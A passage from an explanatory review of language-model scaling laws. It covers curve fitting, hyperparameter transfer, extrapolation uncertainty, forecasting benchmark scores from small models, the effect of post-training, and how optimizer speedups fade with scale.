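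The most widely used version became popular in 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it to plan a language model called Chinchilla. In the notation of Lourie and colleagues, it is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here L is the pretraining loss, p the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens (the N and D of the compute formula). Researchers estimate the other five quantities from their runs. The irreducible error, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters. The coefficient ζ scales this term, and the exponent ι determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. In the third term, η and κ do the same for a limited amount of data. If ι is 0.3, each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by 19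 percent.

With a fixed amount of compute, c = 6pd, a larger model has to train on less text. The best compromise is the point where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as it lost from having less data, which happens when

ι × ζ/p^ι = κ × η/d^κ

Solving for p and d gives the best model size and amount of data for any budget:

p ∝ c^(κ/(ι+κ)),  d ∝ c^(ι/(ι+κ)),  L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ))

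If the two exponents are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Rules such as 20 tokens per parameter are based on this, although the first two influential studies disagreed on whether the rates should be equal. If both exponents are 0.3, the exponent for compute is 0.15, so halving the reducible loss (the part above ε) takes about a hundred times as much compute.

The formula assumes plenty of fresh text. Bryant (2026) points out that it can't represent overfitting, in which a large model learns the quirks of a small dataset, and that it doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. The formula also predicts only loss, and scores on tasks are harder to forecast. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that this is especially true of benchmarks whose results fluctuate during training.

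### Fitting the curve

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides fitting a scaling law into four stages: choosing a recipe for models of different sizes, training them, measuring their loss and fitting a curve to the results. The number of runs is often small. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, and most of those that reported the number of data points had used fewer than 50 for each law.

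An algorithm starts from a guess at the five constants, compares the predicted losses with the measured ones, and adjusts the constants until no small change improves the match. The usual measure of mismatch, the Huber loss, squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one failed run doesn't dominate the fit. The algorithm can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so researchers repeat the search from many starting points (4,500 in Hoffmann's procedure) and keep the best fit. They then predict the planned model's loss by putting its p and d into the formula.

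One training run can supply several data points. Lourie and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every eighth of each main run, then finished training a copy of each checkpoint with a falling learning rate. This gave them final losses for eight amounts of data, using about 40 percent of the compute of eight separate runs.

### Carrying hyperparameters to larger models

The formula describes the best loss a model can reach at a given size, so every run needs suitable hyperparameters, which change with size. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate was 0.004 for models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for models with a billion. There are two common ways to work out a large model's hyperparameters from small models.

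One is to define the settings so that their best values stay the same. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. In a layer ten times as wide, the sum has ten times as many terms, so a training step that moves every weight by the same amount in a coordinated direction can change the sum ten times as much. A learning rate that suited the narrow model may then be far too high. Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, compensates for this. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, it scales both the initial weights and the learning rate of the hidden layers with their width. For a layer of width n,

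learning rate = η₀ ÷ n

where η₀ is the number the team tunes. A learning rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 2,048, but η₀ is unchanged.

The theory behind this method describes infinitely wide networks. According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), it implies that the best η₀ approaches a fixed value as models widen, but doesn't predict how quickly. In practice, the best η₀ often stabilizes early enough for small models to be useful, for reasons that remain poorly understood. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that hyperparameters transfer about as well under the ordinary parametrization after one change, to the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

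Larger runs also change more than width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the method helps mainly early in training, unless the team also adjusts weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the approach to deeper models and longer runs, with separate settings for each part of the network. The best learning rates for each part carried over as models grew in width and depth. The experiments transferred settings found at 50 million parameters to a model with a billion.

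The other method is to fit a second scaling law for the best settings. A team finds the best learning rate at several small sizes, fits a power law to the results and extrapolates to the large model. Early versions used only one measure of scale, such as model size or compute, while later ones use both model size and data. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that a team should transfer the effective learning rate, which depends on the learning rate and weight decay.

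Lourie and colleagues say that many of these methods work reasonably well. They attribute this to large models tolerating a wider range of settings, which makes an approximate rule good enough. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, which affects any scaling law that depends on them.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the research, and kept those with 268 million for the final test. At each size they trained models with randomly chosen values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest.

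They then fitted the law again using only part of the search at each size, and compared its predictions with the best results from the full search. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too scattered to estimate one. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The law based on the full search predicted the best losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character.

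Other choices mattered less than trying enough configurations, without which no law could be fitted. Different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced it by 98 percent, but the law was recognisable even without these refinements.

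Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73 percent chance of including such a configuration at the larger size, while the smaller size takes 16 tries to reach the same chance. A margin of 0.1 bits is more than twenty times the typical error of the accurate law, so a useful fit requires settings that bring the loss much closer to the best achievable.

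The figure of 256 depends on how the researchers searched. They sampled learning rates across four orders of magnitude, from 0.00001 to 0.1. A team that started from settings known to work on similar models would probably need fewer tries, though it might miss the best settings for an unusual design.

By the 6pd formula, training all 256 configurations at all four fitting sizes, including the extra training at lower learning rates, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is less than the SmolLM3 team used for a single standard test. With enough chips, a team can also do all the runs at once.

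### Why poor tuning can look like a failure of transfer

Suppose a team compares two designs at 4 million parameters, using settings from an older model that happen to suit the first design, and the first design does better. At a billion parameters, where both designs work well with a wider range of settings, the second does better. The second design might have done better at both sizes if the team had searched the settings thoroughly, but the team may instead conclude that small experiments don't predict large ones.

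Poor tuning distorts a fitted curve in a similar way. If it raises each small model's loss by a different amount, the scatter can hide the curve. If it raises the loss of the smallest models most, the curve looks steeper than it is, and the predicted loss for a large model is too low.

To explain why small models are harder to tune, Lourie and colleagues use a simplified picture of how loss depends on hyperparameters. Near the best configuration, loss rises roughly like the sides of a bowl. Some directions are steep and others almost flat, so a model with seven hyperparameters may have only two or three combinations of them that matter. The researchers call this the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. If chance differences between runs are negligible, the gap between the best of M random tries and the best achievable loss shrinks as

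gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

They estimate that matching the precision of 100 tries with γ = 2 takes about 14 tries with γ = 1, but 858 with γ = 3. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew. They measured this decline but did not derive it from a theory of how networks learn.

Part of the contrast between 7.9 and 28.1 percent may arise simply because larger models trained on more data have less reducible loss, so a fixed margin of 0.1 bits covers more of it. Even if bad settings always raised the reducible loss by the same percentage, a larger share of configurations would fall within the margin as models grew. Lourie and colleagues tested a model of this kind, in which the best settings and the percentage penalty for missing them stayed the same at every size, and it predicted the results of larger models surprisingly well. The fall in γ suggests that the shape of the loss around the best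 settings changes too, but the percentages alone don't prove it.

### How far the curve reaches

Going from 34 to 268 million parameters multiplies model size by eight, and compute by about 64 if data grows in proportion. When Lourie and colleagues extrapolated further, their forecasts became unstable. They drew separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because estimates of ε varied widely between samples.

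Small models say little about ε because their loss is still far above it. A curve with a high floor and a steep descent can look almost the same, over a limited range, as one with a low floor and a gentler descent. The table shows two invented curves, 1.7 + 2.3x^(−0.15) and 1.2 + 2.8x^(−0.1154), where x is compute relative to the smallest run:

| Relative compute | Loss if ε = 1.7 | Loss if ε = 1.2 |
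|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 3.38 | 3.40 |
| 64 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 19,200 | 2.22 | 2.10 |
| 64 million | 1.86 | 1.55 |

Over the first three rows, which cover the same range of compute as the step from 4 to 34 million parameters, ordinary noise could hide the difference, but by the last row it is 0.31. The curves differ more in compute, since reaching a loss of 1.9 takes about 70 times as much on the first curve as on the second.

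Forecasts from real data are similarly uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs and fitted each with a standard procedure. They then looked for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A better search for the constants narrows this range but may not eliminate it. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, and provide an algorithm that calculates guaranteed bounds on that range.

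Some forecasts across such large gaps in compute have still been accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from an open research project, describes a forecast that the team registered before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast, based on runs with 300 times less compute, came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the standard kind of scaling law to small models, searching over learning rates at each size. It predicted the losses of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, to within 0.7 percent.

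These successes don't contradict Lourie and colleagues, because the fitted runs were different. Even the Marin run with the least compute used 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than ten times as much as a 34-million-parameter run in Lourie's experiments. Even when one forecast from small runs is accurate, another method can give a different one. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven large Marin runs. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of the standard formula to 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much.

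Small percentage errors can matter because loss changes slowly with compute. On the first invented curve, at 19,200 times the starting compute, lowering the loss by another 1 percent takes about a third more compute, so an error of 0.2 percent in the loss corresponds to a difference of about 6 percent in compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a different scaling law to models with at most 30, 60, 100 or 190 million parameters and found that it extrapolated stably to larger ones. But typical errors were 5 to 8 percent, which is too large to choose between designs that differ only slightly.

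### Choosing better runs and a better formula

How a team divides its compute among model sizes affects the forecast as much as the total amount does. Lourie and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which ε is known, so that the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales. If a team fits four evenly spaced sizes and predicts the next one up, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the same amount. An error at the smallest size shifts it by half as much in the opposite direction, and an error at the second-smallest size has no effect. The best plan is therefore to make many runs at the smallest size and a few at the largest, which still take most of the compute. The researchers haven't yet tried this plan.

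The formula itself can also be wrong. Adding separate terms for parameters and data implies that the benefit of more data is the same at every model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of runs and found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate benefits added up to. The standard formula was accurate in the middle of each grid but off by several percent for large models with little data or small models with a great deal. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

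L(p, d) = ε + (ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ)^k

When k is 1, this is the standard formula. The extra constant reduced the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on one grid, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on the other. It helped more when the researchers fitted only runs that used little compute, varying the amount of data for the smallest models and the model size on the shortest training budgets. The standard formula's predictions for the largest models were then off by 10 to 15 percent, and the new formula's by 1 to 1.5 percent. An imperfect formula can therefore also cause errors that seem to come from the small experiments themselves. This can happen even with well-tuned models, because Videau and colleagues had used a fitted law to set the learning rate and batch size of every run.

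### The dispute over models below 100 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues cite a survey by Li and colleagues for the view that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. The survey's own evidence concerns the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to a billion parameters and fitted the standard formula to all of them. The predicted ratio shifted strongly when they used only the models with up to about 100 million parameters. It also changed when they left out runs above or below a certain number of tokens per parameter.

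This shows that, with fairly ordinary tuning, a conclusion about the best ratio can depend heavily on which models the fit includes. Li and colleagues searched for good learning rates but took most other settings from earlier work, so they didn't test whether a search over hundreds of configurations would have removed the problem. Lourie and colleagues did run such a search, and it produced accurate forecasts of loss, but they used one collection of web text and closely related architectures, and their largest model was tiny by commercial standards. They don't claim to predict a frontier run from models this small, and their results on ε are a good reason to avoid doing so.

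The two groups' advice also seems to conflict. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the learning rate, or setting it by a formula, because choosing the best of several at each size made their fits less stable. They suspect the true optimum often lay between the values they tried, so each model fell short by a different amount. Lourie and colleagues' results with 16 configurations fit that explanation. A partial search can add more scatter than it removes, while a fixed rule makes the errors more regular. A thorough search avoids the problem, but few teams have done one.

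They were also estimating different things. Near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, changing the ratio hardly affects the loss, so a scaling law can predict the loss well but the best ratio poorly. In Videau and colleagues' comparison, the two formulas recommend ratios that diverge with scale and differ a hundredfold at frontier scale. A team could therefore trust small models to predict the loss of a somewhat larger one built to the same recipe, yet have good reason to doubt what they imply about dividing a frontier budget between parameters and data.

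## Predicting capabilities and choosing data with small models

A team that can forecast a large model's loss knows how well the model will predict text on average, but not yet whether it will write working programs or answer chemistry questions. Most tokens in held-out text are ordinary words that have little to do with any particular skill, while the answer to a test question may depend on a single number or name. Loss can therefore fall steadily while the score on a test stays flat, jumps or declines.

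### From loss to test scores

Forecasts of test scores usually take two steps. A scaling law predicts the large model's loss, and another curve, fitted to smaller models, converts loss into a score. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used an S-shaped curve for the conversion:

score = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, and b is roughly the score that guessing would give. The constant a is the total rise in score above b, L₀ is the loss at which half of that rise has happened, and k is the steepness, which is negative because scores rise as loss falls. If all the small models do no better than guessing, their results contain almost no information about where scores start to rise.

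*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had studied in 2024. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

The figure comes from one collection of models and tests, and it depends on details of the set-up. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a separate set of models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the other set, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the other set showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A task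 that scaled predictably in someone else's experiments may therefore not do so in a team's own.

### Ranking the options

A developer choosing between collections of training text, known as corpora, may not need an exact forecast. It needs to know which corpus will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues measure this with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that the small runs put in the same order as the large runs:

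decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes ÷ all pairs

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent.

To measure it, they had to train the large models too. They used 25 corpora, including well-known collections of web text and versions with different filtering, source mixtures or no code. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. They took the correct order of the corpora from the one-billion-parameter models' average scores over three seeds on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

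The ranking from a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, was right for about 80 percent of pairs of corpora. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. By the 6ND formula, each 150-million-parameter run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a one-billion-parameter run, or roughly 9 H100-hours instead of more than 400. A team could test all 25 corpora at the small size with less compute than it takes to train one model at the large size.

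Decision accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. A partly trained model was as good a guide as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same compute, so a team doesn't have to wait for every run to finish. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, rankings were consistently predictable with 1/100,000 of the target run's compute, but on BoolQ, only unfinished runs of the one-billion-parameter target models predicted rankings much better than chance.

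Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each corpus and comparing the extrapolated scores. None led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single model size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a scaling law can be used to predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't. Such crossovers appeared often in the data, though random variation made it hard to tell which were real. Errors from fitting the curves may have cancelled the scaling laws' advantage.

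The 80 percent figure applies to a modest jump in scale. The experiment does not show that a 150-million-parameter model would rank corpora equally well for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or one with a very different ratio of tokens to parameters.

### What 80 percent accuracy means for picking a winner

Suppose a team tests ten corpora with small runs and trains its large model on the one that scores highest. If the small runs order 80 percent of pairs correctly, 9 of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. The chance that the team has picked the best corpus is less than 80 percent, because that corpus has to be better than nine rivals. But the chance is well above the 13 percent (0.8⁹) that nine independent comparisons would give, because a corpus that is far ahead of one rival is probably ahead of most of the others.

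The actual chance depends on how far apart the options are. In a simple model, the true scores follow a bell curve and each small run adds a random error that also follows a bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between small and large results, then

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. The table shows the results if the corpora's true scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

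| Number of corpora | Chance of picking the best | Best corpus's average lead over a random choice | Picked corpus's average lead over a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 71% | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 53% | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |

With ten corpora to choose from, the team picks the best one only slightly more than half the time, but it still gets 81 percent of the available improvement on average, because most mistakes are between corpora that are nearly equal. Testing more corpora is worthwhile even though it lowers the chance of picking the best one. If the team needs the best one, it can compare the top few in a larger test.

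Real errors may not average out over repeated tests. If small models systematically favour one kind of text, such as simple educational pages, new seeds will produce the same wrong choice.

### Measuring probabilities instead of right answers

Part of the difficulty comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 10 percent to the correct answer to a four-choice question and 40 percent to its top choice, which is wrong. With better training data, the correct answer rises to 30 percent and the wrong one falls to 35. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, has tripled, but accuracy is unchanged because the model still picks the wrong answer.

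Magnusson and colleagues tried scoring their small models by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, while still judging the large models by accuracy. Probability-based measures like this one made five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the target run's compute, which at 100 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects; ARC; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description; and HumanEval and MBPP, which test the writing of short Python programs.

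Measuring the probability a model assigns to a correct answer, instead of its accuracy, helped most on the programming tests. A model that almost never writes a working program scores close to zero whatever its training data, so its accuracy can't be used to choose between datasets. The probability it assigns to a correct program still varies with the data, and using that probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80 percent.

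On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance even when the researchers judged the small models by probability. It passed 80 percent only when they judged the large models by probability too, which isn't the same as predicting which model solves more problems. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target compute, their benchmark accuracy became a better guide than probability. A capable model's score depends on whether the correct answer beats the alternatives, and the probability of the correct answer alone doesn't account for the alternatives.

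### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks are better than others at separating good options from bad ones. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to identify these benchmarks with little compute. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

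Suppose 25 models score between 30 and 36 percent, with an average of 33. The signal is 6 ÷ 33, or 0.18. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of half a point near the end of training, the noise is 0.5 ÷ 33, or 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. Measuring noise across checkpoints from a single run avoids training extra models, and Heineman and colleagues found that this measure closely tracked the variation between runs with different seeds.

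The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63 percent of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise predicted it alone. A benchmark can reliably separate models only if the differences between their scores are large relative to the fluctuations in each score. The researchers also forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters on 30 benchmarks, and the noise in that model's own scores explained about 43 percent of the variation in forecast error. If a score moves by two points from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast that comes within one point may have done so by luck.

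The researchers then tried three ways to improve the ratio. They dropped the noisiest parts of a benchmark, averaged scores over several checkpoints, and replaced the usual score with bits per byte. Bits per byte is the loss on the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

| Change | Decision accuracy | Forecast error for the 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratio | up 2.6 points | not comparable |
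| Average the last checkpoints, 30 benchmarks combined | 68.9% to 71.3% | 1.03% to 0.86% |
| Use bits per byte, 30 benchmarks combined | 77.0% to 83.7% | 2.3% to 0.4% |

The starting figures differ because the averaging test used models with 60 million parameters to rank those with a billion, while the bits-per-byte test used models with 150 million. The averaging test also already scored models in bits per byte.

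Dropping questions can help because many benchmarks contain bad ones. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5 percent of questions had errors, half were also among the 20 with the worst signal-to-noise ratio. A larger benchmark is therefore not always better for comparing models. Averaging checkpoints requires only some extra evaluation and also made comparisons between unfinished runs more reliable.

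Bits per byte made the largest difference, raising decision accuracy on 90 percent of the benchmarks and reducing forecast error on 73 percent. Decision accuracy rose from 68 to 95 percent on MBPP and from 51 to 90 percent on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models, so the 90 percent on Minerva MATH is how often small models predicted which large model would give the reference solutions a higher probability. It doesn't contradict the finding in *DataDecide* that small models couldn't predict which large model would solve more mathematics problems. Forecast error also rose sharply on a few benchmarks, including SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, where it went from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

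### When equal loss means equal capability

Researchers who change the model and leave the data alone may be able to avoid benchmarks almost entirely. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on ordinary text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. For models trained on the same data, the relationship followed a curve:

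test loss ≈ K × (L − E)^κ + E′

L is the loss on ordinary text, E and E′ are the lowest losses that the training data allows on that text and on the test, respectively, and K and κ are fitted constants. Better models are further down the curve. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether that moved the models to a different curve.

Model size, the length of text the model processes at once and the optimizer's settings had little or no effect on the curve, and changing the tokenizer had only minor effects. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token, hardly moved the curve. Changing the training data moved it substantially, and just removing duplicate documents from one corpus moved it slightly. Two models trained on the same data to the same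 loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, regardless of their designs.

Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence, and their case for small-scale experiments depends on it. If one architecture reaches every loss with less compute than another, it also reaches the corresponding skills with less compute, so a researcher can compare the two without knowing which skills appear at which loss. They tested the correspondence on transformers with two placements of the normalization layers. On several easy benchmarks, the relationship between accuracy and loss followed the same trend for both kinds of model.

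The evidence is stronger for loss on test answers than for accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that some of their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although their test loss followed the curve. A small experiment can't confirm that two designs will be equally good at skills neither has acquired yet.

The correspondence between loss and task performance breaks down when the data changes, because models with the same average loss can have different strengths. A model trained on a lot of code may predict programs well and conversation badly, while another does the reverse, so which one has the lower loss depends on the held-out text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. When loss was measured on held-out text from C4, the models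 trained on RedPajama reached good CoQA scores at a higher loss than those trained on C4, but the order reversed when loss was measured on held-out computer code.

For this reason, Lourie and colleagues limit their method to research on models and say that small experiments are of limited use for predicting the effects of new data. *DataDecide* reports somewhat more hopeful results, with rankings based directly on benchmarks right four times out of five. But those rankings depended on choosing suitable benchmarks, and an error rate of one in five is high when the corpora are close. Teams working on data have to combine many noisy measures instead of using a single precise one, as architecture teams can.

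### What post-training adds

The correspondence describes models straight after pretraining. After post-training, models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability.

This became disputed in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most methods in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress that developers could use to agree on limits. Kaplan replied in December that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

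*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan in which three OpenAI models have almost the same pretraining loss. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

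*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's loss figures, which changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pachocki accepts part of the objection. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), his post lists advances outside pretraining among the difficulties with his proposal.

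Outsiders can measure the perplexity of models with downloadable weights, which makes it easier to estimate how much of these models' progress loss misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov examined 19 such reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. On this estimate, about half of the improvement came from something other than better text prediction, such as post-training or more computation when answering. The share may differ for leading closed models.

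Researchers can still use loss to compare architectures, because a design that reaches a lower loss on the same data gives post-training a better starting point.

In reinforcement learning, small models are awkward substitutes for large ones, because a model that never solves a task has no successful attempts to learn from. Similarly, the mathematics benchmarks in *DataDecide* were uninformative because models with up to a billion parameters were too weak to show differences in accuracy. In pretraining, a researcher can use probabilities when accuracy is uninformative, but reinforcement learning on hard problems needs at least occasional successes. A team can either choose easier tasks for a small model and risk findings that apply only to easy tasks, or run the experiment on a stronger model, which costs more.

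The comparisons by Kaplan and Ivanov show how much finished models differ at a given loss, but not whether a short reinforcement learning run on a small model predicts the result of a long run on a large one. Testing this would take an experiment like *DataDecide* for post-training, with the same methods applied at several model sizes and enough large runs to check the rankings.

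## Techniques whose benefit changes with model size

A new design can outperform an old one in every small experiment and still do worse in a frontier run, because the gap between them may change as models grow. Researchers usually express the benefit of a technique as a compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. A multiplier of 2 means that the new method needs half the compute. Multipliers often depend on scale, so one measured at one model size may not apply at others.

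### Constant, fading and growing benefits

On a graph of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each method appears as a roughly straight line sloping downwards, and the horizontal distance between two lines gives the compute multiplier. If the lines are parallel, the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every size, and one good test is enough to measure it. If they converge, the benefit shrinks as compute grows, and the new method is worse beyond the point where they cross. If they spread apart, the benefit grows, and a small-scale test understates it.

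Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A/C^a and the new method's is B/C^b, where C is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) of compute, so

compute multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the multiplier is constant. If b is smaller than a, the multiplier shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, and if b is larger, it grows. The lines cross where the multiplier is 1, at C = (A/B)^(1/(a − b)).

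The table uses invented numbers. The old method's reducible loss is 2.00/x^0.10 and the new method's is 1.90/x^0.09, where x is compute relative to the smallest test.

| Relative compute | Old method | New method | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

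In the smallest test, the new method needs 40 percent less compute than the old one. The two methods are equally efficient at 169 times the compute of that test, which corresponds to a model only 13 times as large if data grows in proportion to model size. At 10,000 times the compute, the new method would need 50 percent more than the old one.

### An optimizer comparison in which the benefit faded

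Papers proposing new optimizers often claim that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and were mostly trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

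They tuned in three phases. First, for six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. Second, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and retuned only those for six more combinations. Third, they fitted a formula to the earlier results to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To measure speed, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach each other optimizer's final loss.

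Many of the larger claims relied on weak baselines. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with a learning rate taken from GPT-3, and correcting it made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Their speedup was greatest at 130 million parameters, fell to roughly 1.3-fold at the middle sizes, and was only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was no better than AdamW's. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

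The real gain at 1.2 billion parameters may be even smaller, because the comparison is based on tokens and such optimizers do extra computation at each step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10 percent, but even that could cancel most of a 1.1-fold advantage.

The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers shrank as models got larger, but at a fixed model size it grew with more training text. Among these optimizers, Muon led at up to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. A team training a small model on a lot of text could therefore reasonably choose a different optimizer from a team training a large model on less.

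### Fading benefit or poor tuning?

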